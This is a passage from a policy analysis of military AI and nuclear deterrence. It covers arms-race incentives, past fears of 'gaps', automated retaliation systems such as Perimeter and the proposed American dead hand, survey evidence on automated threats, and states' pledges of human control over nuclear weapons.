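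A secure second-strike force instead raises the payoff for being left behind. If a state that falls behind in AI can still retaliate, its position may be worth 1.5 rather than 0. With the original payoff of 2 for building alone, holding back is then better whatever the rival does. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends that the United States put avoiding strategic disaster ahead of winning the race, partly by developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces.

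Aschenbrenner answers worries about safety by arguing that a country with a comfortable lead can slow down near the end of the race and make its AI safe. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan assumes China will not attack first, and that the United States could then intimidate or disarm a nuclear power without unacceptable losses. The United States cannot rely on either assumption while China can retaliate.

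### Fears that were wrong and fears that were right

The game does not specify how likely a rival is to build. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) argues that American experts have overestimated this likelihood before. It describes two "mistaken sprints", for the atomic bomb and the intercontinental missile. The bomber gap of the 1950s is a third example, but other fears from the same period proved right.

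| What Americans feared | What was true | When they learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Germany would get the atomic bomb first | Germany decided against an all-out effort in June 1942 | Late 1944, from captured papers |
| The Soviet Union was building a much larger bomber force | It had built far fewer long-range bombers than the forecasts assumed | From July 1956, through spy-plane flights |
| The Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles | The United States was ahead | 1961, mainly from satellite photographs |
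| The Soviet Union would build a hydrogen bomb | It was already working on one | August 1953, when it tested a thermonuclear device |
| The Soviet Union kept biological weapons in breach of a treaty | It had a very large secret programme | 1989, from a defector; Russia admitted it in 1992 |

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable at the time. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Germany controlled uranium mines in occupied Czechoslovakia. But Germany's armaments chief, Albert Speer, and its physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Belfield and Ruhl accept that American scientists were right to press ahead in 1942, given how little they knew. They add that the Manhattan Project also brought forward the Soviet bomb, because Soviet spies stole its secrets.

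In November 1944 an American team in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left the project once he learned that the Germans had given up, but almost all of his colleagues stayed. The United States tested its first bomb the following July and used two against Japan, although it had not started the project because of Japan's nuclear research.

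By the usual account, the belief in a bomber gap came partly from a Moscow air show in 1955, where the Soviet air force flew the same few bombers past the crowd more than once and Western observers counted them as a larger fleet. Congress paid for more American bombers. U-2 spy planes began to correct the error in 1956, but the United States kept building B-52s until 1962.

Estimates of Soviet missiles were also far too high. Daniel Ellsberg, who was then an analyst at RAND, later wrote that a 1961 American intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet intercontinental missiles at four, against about 40 American ones. The declassified estimate gives a range of 10 to 25 launchers, which is still fewer than the United States had. The Army and Navy had doubted that the Soviet Union was ahead, but the Air Force, which would operate most of the new missiles, believed it was. The United States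 later deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In all three cases, the programme continued after the fear behind it had gone.

The hydrogen bomb is the best case for building first. When President Truman ordered faster work on it in January 1950, Soviet physicists were already studying one. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness and gone ahead anyway. In the game, that puts p close to 1. But the government's scientific advisers, who opposed a crash programme, had argued that America's large stock of atomic bombs would deter the Soviet Union from using a hydrogen bomb. They thought being second would be tolerable, which is a separate question from whether the rival will build.

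Two rivals can each fear that the other is secretly building weapons when only one of them is, as happened with biological weapons. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons and then secretly expanded its own programme. Suspicion grew in 1979, when anthrax from a military laboratory killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Some Soviet scientists said later they had believed the American programme was still running in secret. The Americans were right about the Soviet Union, yet they kept to defensive research and relied on nuclear weapons for deterrence.

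Five famous cases can't show how often such fears are right, because historians write more about dramatic mistakes than about sound estimates. The cases still matter because Americans continue to cite the Manhattan Project as a model. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) objects that such nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

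### What officials claim about a rival's AI

The American AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January openly puts speed first. Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins". He accepted that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risk that AI does something other than what its users intend. The armed forces are to receive the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in law, and Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where he wanted obstacles removed.

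This is pre-emptive development, but it differs from the missile gap because Hegseth claimed that the United States was already ahead of its adversaries and had to extend its lead. He didn't name a rival country or system, and he attributed the race to the fast pace of innovation at American companies. By that reasoning, the Pentagon would have to hurry even if China's progress stopped. The unclassified text doesn't mention nuclear forces, although a classified annex covers further projects.

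Chinese official texts claim that China is the one behind. China's 2017 national AI plan noted that the major developed countries were treating AI as a strategy for competitiveness and security. The 2019 defence white paper warned of "technology surprise" and a growing "technological generation gap", and said that China's forces lagged far behind the world's leading militaries. It also noted that military use of AI was spreading quickly. These passages present American progress as a reason to modernise, but they concern the armed forces as a whole and don't connect AI to nuclear missiles.

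Russia's public case is vaguer. President Putin told a Moscow conference in November 2023 that a Western monopoly in AI was unacceptable, and he promised a new national strategy. He complained mainly that Western search engines and language models ignored Russian culture. The speech clearly shows a leader citing foreign AI as a reason to move faster, but it is weak evidence of a military response.

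Chinese military researchers are much more specific about nuclear weapons. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a *New York Times* review, published on 23 November, of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. The researchers fear that AI could help American forces find, track and strike China's missiles faster. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that the United States could cut the time it takes to make nuclear decisions from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less.

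The 90-second figure is a prediction about a rival. There is no public evidence that the United States has or is building such a system, and a president would still need to hear the options and give the order. But the prediction could affect Chinese policy even if it is wrong, as the bomber forecasts affected American policy.

### What each side knows, and who gains

Researchers in either country can learn a lot about the other's commercial AI by reading its papers and trying many of its models. They know much less about which models the other's armed forces have connected to sensors and weapons, or how well those systems work. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that even good tests of its abilities are imprecise. Overhead photographs of Soviet bases ended the errors that led to the bomber and missile gaps, but a photograph of a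 data centre doesn't show what software runs inside it.

Advances in AI are also easy to fake. Belfield and Ruhl cite the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warns that a state could do this and lead others to spend heavily on trying to copy something nobody can do. Governments have reason to exaggerate what they have if they want to deter rivals, and to hide it if they want to surprise them.

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, therefore thinks a slow race would be worse than a fast one. In her chapter of the same collection as Fearon's, she argues that the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI arrives, when states are likely to misjudge each other, and that faster development that rivals could observe would shorten this period. Her argument depends on moderate openness, and she concedes that a state betting on a temporary edge might prefer secrecy. Miles Brundage,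 a former OpenAI policy researcher, replies in the same collection that speed leads companies and governments to neglect safety and security. The Pentagon's strategy gives some support to his view, since it treats testing as a possible obstacle and keeps part of the programme secret.

Claims of a gap also help the people who make them. AI companies can use competition with China to argue against regulation, and the armed forces can use it to ask for money. Rendall and colleagues cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that almost all promotion of the story that China is racing to superintelligence comes from people and organisations linked to the United States. Rendall and colleagues also find that China does not yet appear intent on such a race, at least in public. Chinese military academics benefit from describing a frightening American threat too, because it makes their own research more important.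 A motive to exaggerate is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. American officials who warned about Soviet biological weapons also had motives to exaggerate, and the Soviet programme was real.

Such claims can come true because states act on them. In the original game, a state that puts the chance of its rival building at 40 per cent does not build. If an alarming report raises the state's estimate to 60 per cent, it builds. Once the rival finds out, its best choice is to build too, because it then gets 1 instead of 0. Both states end up with 1, and the report looks correct.

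Parts of this process are public. In its 2027 budget documents, the Pentagon promises to win an "AI arms race", and Chinese researchers write about what American AI could do to their missiles. These statements pass the rivalry test more clearly than the evidence on any single weapon does. On the response test, there is still no public case of either government changing a programme because of the other's claims.

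The Chinese studies are also the most direct sign yet of a nuclear link, because the researchers name American AI as a danger to China's ability to retaliate, but they are not statements of policy. Recent studies came too late to explain the silo fields, but they could still influence how many of the silos China fills, how many missiles it sends to sea and whether it relies more on launch on warning.

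## The argument that a credible deterrent needs AI

Even governments that don't expect a rival to win the AI race may fear that their own nuclear threats will stop working without AI. A deterrent is credible if an adversary believes the country would carry out its threat to retaliate. The journalist Ross Andersen predicted in 2023 that if any country put AI into its command and control, others would follow, "if only to maintain a credible deterrent". *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) quotes him in support of the view that AI is fuelling a new arms race.

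People who say that a credible deterrent needs AI may mean any of four things:

- AI keeps a country's warning and command systems working while it is under attack.
- Automatic retaliation makes a nuclear threat easier to believe.
- Conventional forces equipped with AI can deter a war.
- A threat of sabotage can deter a rival from trying to dominate everyone else through AI.

Only the first two would put AI into nuclear command, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the other.

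### Keeping command working under attack

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019), two American specialists in nuclear command argue that new weapons are shrinking the time a president has to respond. A hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch, and a stealthy one might destroy part of the command system before anyone noticed it. An enemy that expected to cut the president off from the nuclear forces might think it could strike without retaliation. In their view, AI could detect the attack sooner and find the best available response.

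But a faster decision is only one way to respond to a surprise attack. The first option on Lowther and McGiffin's own list is a force that can absorb the attack and still retaliate, for example with missiles that move by road and rail. They object that this means accepting many American deaths in the first strike. Automatic retaliation would not save those people either, because it could destroy weapons the enemy had not yet fired but could not stop missiles already in flight.

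Lowther (2019) gives a better reason in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*. He fears that both the peacetime network and the smaller one meant to survive an attack could fail before the president gives an order. This is a strong argument for tougher communications and more backup command posts, but a much weaker one for letting software choose the response. AI might help strengthen the network by finding its weak points.

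The Soviet Union went a long way towards automatic warning without modern AI. *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) reports that Soviet engineers planned to let operators check satellite warnings by eye, but later dropped the idea. They argued that experts had written and tested the software, while operators had less training and might be emotional. Operators could still report that they thought a warning was wrong. The engineers' argument leaves out that operators may know things the satellites don't. Petrov drew on such knowledge in 1983 when he judged a warning to be false.

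### What Perimeter did, and whom it kept in the chain

Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand", is the precedent usually cited for automatic retaliation. By the usual account, once a senior official had switched it on, it used seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors to check for nuclear explosions. If it detected signs of them but the link to the General Staff still worked, it waited, probably for between 15 minutes and an hour. If no further signs of attack appeared, it shut down, on the assumption that leaders were still alive to give orders. If it detected signs of explosions and the link was dead, the officers in its bunker could fire command rockets, which would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

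On this account, a person had to decide to switch Perimeter on, and a person had to decide to fire the rockets. Some details remain uncertain. In interviews in the early 1990s, one Soviet general described a fully automatic system, while another said the leadership had rejected one as too dangerous. Most later accounts include the officers. Ryabikhin notes that the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but that reports of AI software at its centre are unconfirmed.

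The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, which is odd if its purpose was to frighten the United States. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) takes its title from a joke about this mistake in the film *Dr. Strangelove*. In an interview on KPBS (2009), the journalist Nicholas Thompson contrasted Perimeter with the American command aircraft that stayed in the air around the clock. Washington told Moscow about the aircraft to deter an attack.

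A secret system can't make a threat more believable, but it can reassure its owner. Valery Yarynich, who helped develop Perimeter, said that a Soviet leader who received a doubtful warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he died. If he was right, Perimeter reduced the pressure to launch on warning. That makes it better evidence for the value of a backup command system than for the claim that automation strengthens threats. Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, added a danger too. RAND lists a false indication of attack from it among three main routes to an accidental nuclear war.

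### The proposal for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin's 2019 proposal goes further than Perimeter. The president would decide in advance how to respond to various attacks. AI would then detect an attack, pick the matching response and direct the forces to carry it out. After heavy criticism, Lowther replied that AI was only one of four options. The others were a force better able to survive an attack, a policy of striking first on warning of an attack, and new missiles close to the enemy that would give it equally little time to respond. He also said that they had chosen a provocative title to draw readers.

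They gave more detail in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024). A new president would go through possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would speed up warning and remind the president of the chosen response, but the president would still give the order. In automatic mode, which the president could switch on in a crisis, the system would find the closest match among the attacks already considered and authorise the launch chosen for it. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree at each step. If they disagreed, a person would step in.

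Manual mode has an advantage because presidents don't take part in the regular command exercises, so a president might face the decision for the first time during an attack. But advisers could rehearse the options with a president without AI.

Lowther and McGiffin write that their design avoids giving AI the authority to decide, but this is only partly true in automatic mode. The president would have decided in advance how to respond to a certain kind of attack, but the software would decide whether that attack was happening. Petrov also had to judge whether an attack was happening in 1983. Perimeter would have waited for nuclear explosions, so a false satellite warning could not have set it off by itself. The American system would act on the warning, and extra algorithms would add little protection if they all made the same mistake.

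Lowther replies that people make mistakes too, and that layers of checks have prevented disaster so far. This is a fair point about AI in general, but automatic mode would remove one of those layers, the president's judgement at the time of the attack.

### Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance

A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if the other side can retaliate, because carrying it out would be suicidal. The economist Thomas Schelling's solution was "the threat that leaves something to chance". A leader can create a situation that might get out of control and leave a rival to decide whether to run the risk. The leader then doesn't have to convince the rival that he would choose war. The standard comparison is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window,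 only the other can swerve to avoid a crash.

A threat can deter even when the chance of war is small. Suppose a state would lose 10 by backing down in a dispute and 1,000 in a nuclear war. If it stands firm, its expected loss is 1,000 multiplied by the chance of war, so it should back down when that chance is above 1 per cent. It would stand firm if it thought there was a 0.5 per cent chance that a human leader would carry out a threat, but give way if automation raised that chance to 2 per cent.

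The state making the threat runs the same risk. If it also has 10 at stake and 1,000 to lose, it should want to stop when the risk reaches 1 per cent. A rival with 50 at stake would hold out until the risk reached 5 per cent. Schelling's method therefore favours whichever side cares more about the dispute, unless the other has made itself unable to stop.

A permanent automatic system could also launch by accident in years without a dispute. If the risk is 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one accident in 30 years is 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 3 per cent. If an accident would mean a loss of 1,000, the expected loss over that period is about 30. To break even, the system would have to win three disputes worth 10 each that its owner would otherwise have lost.

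If the system were on only during crises, for two weeks a year at the same daily risk, the chance of an accident over 30 years would fall to about 0.1 per cent and the average loss to about 1. But the daily risk may be higher in a crisis. If it were ten times as high, the average loss would be about 11, slightly more than one dispute is worth.

An override would reduce the danger of accidents by letting a leader stop a mistaken launch. It would also weaken the threat, because a rival that knows about the override may expect the leader to use it.

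### How British MPs and the public reacted to an automated threat

No state is known to have used an automated launch system to coerce another, so *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested the idea with surveys in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, the war in Ukraine had ended in 2025, and President Putin, still in power, threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

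In one version, Putin would take the final decision, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that Putin had given the order and, in the automated version, that the system was on. Credibility was measured by asking participants to estimate the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked. Willingness to back down was measured by asking whether they would support British strikes alongside NATO.

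| Sample | How the study differed | Credibility of the automated threat | Willingness to back down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Each person read one version, which stated who or what would take the final decision | 12.3 percentage points higher | Significantly higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | The same, without the statement about the final decision | Higher | No significant difference |
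| 117 MPs, October 2024 | The February wording, but each MP read both versions in random order | No difference, at about 39 per cent in both | Higher, with support for strikes about 9 percentage points lower |

In the first public sample, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 per cent when it was not, but overall support for the strikes stayed between 42 and 47 per cent. A vaguer nuclear threat was less credible and less effective than either explicit threat.

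Automation also raised the public's estimate of the chance of an accidental Russian launch by more than 13 points in the first study, but it had no significant effect on the MPs' estimates. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected automation to increase public support for military spending and for a firmer commitment to Britain's own nuclear weapons. It had no significant effect on either, possibly because people already found Russia very threatening in both versions.

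The automated threat was both more credible and more effective only in the first sample. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (August 2026), Schwartz and Horowitz oversimplify their results by saying that automation had both effects. The MPs are the most interesting case because they became less willing to strike without thinking a nuclear attack more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or that they thought an automated system would make backing down easier to explain to voters. The study did not test either explanation, and the difference of nine percentage points represents only about ten MPs.

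The 39 per cent estimate doesn't fit Schelling's calculation very well. An MP who took it literally and still supported the strikes would have to value the defence of Estonia at more than 390 on a scale where nuclear war is a loss of 1,000. Some may value the alliance that highly, but people probably don't treat a percentage in a survey as odds they would risk their lives on.

A survey can't show how a prime minister would act with lives at stake, secret intelligence to consider and allies to consult. Participants also knew for certain that the automated system was on. A real leader would have to judge whether Putin was bluffing, and Putin would have good reason to bluff, because a real system could destroy Russia by mistake. The study didn't test whether any leader would be willing to give up that much control.

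A social media argument in the summer of 2025 came a little closer to a real test. Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, alluded to Dead Hand while arguing with President Trump. Trump then ordered two nuclear submarines to move to "the appropriate regions", according to Axios' *Trump orders nuclear submarines closer to Russia "just in case"* (2025). The Kremlin played down the move and called for less nuclear rhetoric, as Shelton (2025) reported in *Russia warns against 'nuclear rhetoric' amid Trump row*. The allusion did not make Washington back down. But Medvedev was not the president and had set no clear red line, so the episode is weak evidence of how leaders would respond to a system they believed was switched on.

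### Conventional forces and the threat of sabotage

The third claim avoids the problem of suicidal threats, because a state that can stop an invasion with conventional weapons deters by denial and doesn't need to threaten nuclear war. Russia's history supports this. Ryabikhin describes how Moscow relied more on nuclear weapons as its conventional forces decayed after the Cold War, and how its 1993 doctrine dropped the Soviet promise not to use them first. Some Russians saw this as a stopgap until the army recovered. If AI-guided drones could stop an army at the border, a defender might likewise depend less on nuclear threats.

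But good conventional weapons can also threaten nuclear forces. According to Ryabikhin, Russia's military worries that long-range precision weapons could destroy its means of retaliation, and an American programme for fast conventional strikes led it to look for a counter. Defenders of the third claim can reply that a short-range drone that destroys tanks in Estonia can't reach missile launchers in Siberia. This is a good answer for most such weapons, though Ukraine overcame its drones' limited range by smuggling them close to Russian bomber bases.

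The fourth claim is about deterring AI projects and doesn't require AI in anyone's nuclear forces. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or, if necessary, by bombing its data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Its main attraction is that states could restrain each other without a treaty or much trust, because each would know that a bid for dominance was likely to fail.

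But to deter a state, sabotage has to be much more reliable than nuclear retaliation. In Schelling's calculation, a 1 per cent chance of war was enough because the loss was a hundred times the prize. A state whose AI project is sabotaged may lose only the project. Suppose success is worth 100 and a wrecked project means a loss of 10. The average payoff from building is then 100(1 − s) − 10s, where s is the chance that sabotage succeeds, and s has to exceed 91 per cent for the state to prefer not to build. Bombing would increase the builder's loss, but it could also start a war between nuclear powers.

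The rival would also have to know when to act. The Modern War Institute at West Point compares this with the first Soviet nuclear test, which American and British aircraft detected by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. Some American officials still refused to believe the test had happened. Nobody has a comparable way to detect superintelligence, so a state might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

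The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a more pessimistic argument, that if the winner of the race takes everything, each side will release an unsafe system before its rival does, and the threat of destruction will restrain neither. Supporters of sabotage can reply that sabotage is meant to prevent this situation by ensuring that nobody can expect to win. Both arguments assume that a decisive AI lead is possible, which is doubtful while the loser can still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

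### When a deterrent looks like preparation for an attack

One way to judge whether a measure will alarm a rival is to ask whether it would help its owner more in striking first or in striking back. By this test, software that finds mobile launchers would be more alarming than a flying command post, because the software is most useful before an attack and the command post after one.

| Measure | What a rival might fear | A less alarming design |
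|---|---|---|
| Better warning and communications | Preparation to keep fighting after a first strike | Sensors that detect launches but can't track launchers |
| Automatic retaliation | Protection for an invasion, or a war that starts by mistake | A system that waits for nuclear explosions, leaves the last decision to officers and stays off in peacetime |
| Conventional forces with AI | A way to destroy its nuclear weapons without using any | Short-range weapons kept away from nuclear bases |
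| Sabotage of AI projects | The first step in a wider attack | Stated limits on which projects are targets, and no intrusion into military networks |

The trigger matters most for automatic retaliation. A system that waits for nuclear explosions at home can't protect an invasion of Estonia, because NATO could fight there without triggering it. The system in the British survey could protect one because it would respond to conventional strikes. Schwartz and Horowitz call Perimeter fundamentally defensive for a similar reason, but warn that another state could use automation for conquest.

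Two of Lowther and McGiffin's alternatives to AI would be at least as alarming. One is to strike first on warning. The other is to put missiles near an adversary's borders, in the hope that fear would lead it to negotiate. But General Viktor Yesin, a former senior officer in Russia's missile forces, said in 2018 that American missiles in Europe would leave Russia no choice but to replace its policy of retaliation with one of pre-emptive strikes, according to Russian Defense Policy's *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*.

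Russian and Western governments also mean different things by deterrence. Zatsepina explains that the Russian word *sderzhivanie* is closer to "restraining" or "holding back". In the West, deterrence usually means threatening to respond if an enemy acts. The Russian concept also includes acting early to shape what the enemy does, in peace and in war, by nuclear, conventional and non-military means. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine deliberately leaves an enemy unsure of the scale, time and place of retaliation.

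This difference could make an AI adviser dangerous even if it worked as its designers intended. Suppose Russia disperses its missiles early in a crisis to restrain NATO. An American program that treats dispersal as preparation for an attack might recommend a higher alert, which Russian officers could take as proof that they were right to move. Zatsepina discusses how such systems might behave and makes no claim about what Russia has installed. The contrast is less sharp in practice. Trump's submarine order was an early and deliberately vague signal of the kind she associates with Moscow, and Lavikainen (2025), in *US nuclear signalling towards Russia*, judged it useful for deterring Russian nuclear coercion.

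There is evidence of rivalry behind these arguments. Zatsepina finds that Russian leaders describe Western military AI as a threat and stress the need to catch up, while Lowther and McGiffin justify their proposal by pointing to Russia and China. But Perimeter is evidence against Andersen's prediction that if one country automates, others will copy it. American newspapers had described Perimeter by 1993, and the United States has still not built a similar system.

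North Korea has come closest to publicly adopting automatic retaliation. It declared in 2022 that if an attack endangered its nuclear command system, a nuclear strike would follow "automatically and immediately". Software could carry this out, but so could officers with standing orders. The Modern War Institute suggests that Golden Dome might push other states towards automation if they fear that too few of their missiles would get through. The reason for automating would be an attack on the command system in the first case and a missile shield in the second. No government is publicly known to have automated its launch procedure because a rival had adopted AI.

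## Promises of human control and other limits

China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have all promised some form of human control over their weapons. States in an unchecked arms race would probably reject any limit that might slow them down, so these promises may be a sign of restraint. How much restraint they show depends on what each government gave up by making them.

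### Who has promised what

*Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) collects most of the official statements on human control. They differ on which part of the process people must control, and none is a treaty.

| Statement | What people must control | Form |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | "All actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons | Joint working paper |
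| United States and China, November 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | Each government's account of a meeting between presidents |
| US Congress, 2024 | The execution of the president's decisions | Statement of policy in a law |
| China, November 2025 | "Relevant weapon systems" | White paper |
| Russia, May 2026 | Human judgement plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | National report to a treaty conference |
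| United States, May 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons | National report to a treaty conference |

The 2022 wording is the most demanding because "informing" also covers the warnings and analysis that leaders receive. The 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Saalman points out that a year later China went back to the phrase "relevant weapon systems", which it had used at the UN in 2021. That phrase could cover more weapons than the 2024 statement, but it is unclear whether it includes nuclear weapons.

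The American promise has survived a change of president, even though the Trump administration's military AI strategy prioritises speed. It is also the only such promise with some basis in law, which AI Frontiers identifies as Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025. Congress could repeal that section. American support has weakened elsewhere. The State Department's first draft of a 2023 declaration on military AI included the pledge to keep human control over nuclear weapons, but the published version omits it.

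Kimball lists no promise of human control from India, Israel, North Korea or Pakistan. North Korea has declared that it would retaliate automatically if an attack endangered its command system.

Perry World House observes that governments have found it relatively easy to promise that no algorithm will launch nuclear weapons by itself. Few leaders would want to hand over that power. The three Western states described their pledge as "long-standing policy", and Russia called its approach an "immutable constant". AI has therefore led governments to restate their launch rules but not to change them, so the promises don't pass the nuclear link test.

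### Why the nuclear powers opposed a UN demand

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this principle into practice, but it is not legally binding.

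No nuclear-armed state voted for it. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, set out the reasons they gave:

- Russia thought the nuclear-armed states should discuss the matter among themselves first.
- The United States, Britain and France objected that the text left out AI's potential benefits for nuclear command. China's reasoning was similar.
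- Pakistan argued that the text overlooked AI risks outside nuclear command, as well as differences in how states run their command systems and what they disclose.

The voting record suggests that human control was not the main point of dispute. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), states voted separately on only two paragraphs, one about technical failings such as hallucinations and one that put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026. No state forced a separate vote on the demand for human control. The nuclear powers seem to have objected more to supervision by other states, although a government that disliked the demand could have cited these other objections instead.

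The United States and Russia were more isolated in a vote on military AI in general. According to the United Nations, that resolution passed by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions. The other three opponents were Burundi, Israel and North Korea. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes its new objection that the process could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology". Because the resolution did little more than arrange further discussion, this objection is closer to what one would expect from a state that thinks it is in a race.

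The discussions that followed have produced no firm limits. Kimball calls the June 2026 talks on military AI in Geneva inconclusive. The Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that separate negotiations on autonomous weapons ended in November with an agreement to keep talking. At a conference on 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those states had boycotted the conference, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

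But five of the nine nuclear-armed states are willing to pay for research and discussion on the subject. The UN's disarmament research institute set up a centre on AI and security in the summer of 2026 with money from China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). Funding this work does not restrict what they can build.

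### What "human in the loop" leaves open

The human in the loop could be a president, an officer who confirms a warning or a crew member who turns a key. It could even be a president who made the choice months earlier, as in Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode, in which software determines whether the attack is happening. A government could claim that this mode kept the decision in human hands, but the mode would be harder to reconcile with the UN text, which urges states to ensure that their systems do not "autonomously initiate decisions".

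None of the promises sets a minimum time for the decision. A president who has 30 seconds to approve a recommendation is in the loop, but can do little except trust it. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) argues that if AI makes events move so fast that people need AI to keep up, it is unclear what their control amounts to.

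The quality of an officer's information matters as much as the time available to decide. Suppose warning software raises a false alarm once every 10,000 days, and an officer who can check it against independent evidence rejects 90 per cent of false alarms. One would then get past the officer about every 270 years. If all the evidence comes through the same software, the officer might reject only 10 per cent. One would then get through about every 30 years, nine times as often, even though both systems have a human in the loop.

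Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, argues in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026) that AI may do more harm by shaping what commanders believe than by gaining authority over weapons. He distinguishes nuclear command and control, which is the exercise of authority, from NC3, which includes the equipment that makes that possible. A government can keep all the authority with humans while AI spreads through the equipment.

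Something like this is already happening around the American nuclear forces. Admiral Correll, the head of Strategic Command, told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission and helped to interpret vast streams of data. This doesn't break the American promise if officers check the results, and some of it may be for Strategic Command's work outside NC3. But the promise covers "informing" the president, and the public can't know how much officers check.

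Weapons that have both nuclear and conventional roles expose another gap in these promises. Saalman notes that the United States promises "human control" for nuclear decisions but only "human judgement" over the use of force with conventional weapons. A B-52 bomber can carry either kind of weapon, and the same planning software might be used for both.

### Why software is harder to inspect than missiles

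The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads, and experts on both sides could check the measurement against an objective standard. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast this case with AI, where no comparable measurement shows whether a system will behave dangerously. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside these systems, but their methods don't yet give conclusive evidence that all experts would accept.

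Cheating is also much easier with software. A state that wanted a military advantage from breaking a missile ban might have to hide 100 missiles. If spies and satellites had a 5 per cent chance of finding each one, independently of the others, their chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 per cent. The state would need to hide only one working copy of a forbidden program, so the chance of finding it would remain 5 per cent. Engineers could also install the program after the inspectors had left.

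Inspectors could more easily check the equipment and people around the software. Kimball wants warning software to have no physical connection to launch systems, and an inspector could look for a cable between them. Inspectors could also watch an exercise to see whether officers have time to question a warning. A digital fingerprint, a short number that a computer calculates from a program's code, could show that the code had not changed since an earlier visit.

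In all of these checks, the owner chooses what the inspectors see, so finding nothing wrong at one command post proves little if there is another elsewhere. Governments also have good reason to keep foreigners out of their command posts, since anyone who learns how a system works may learn how to attack it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that states may have no means of verifying human control over each other's nuclear weapons.

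### Reviews, appeals and firebreaks

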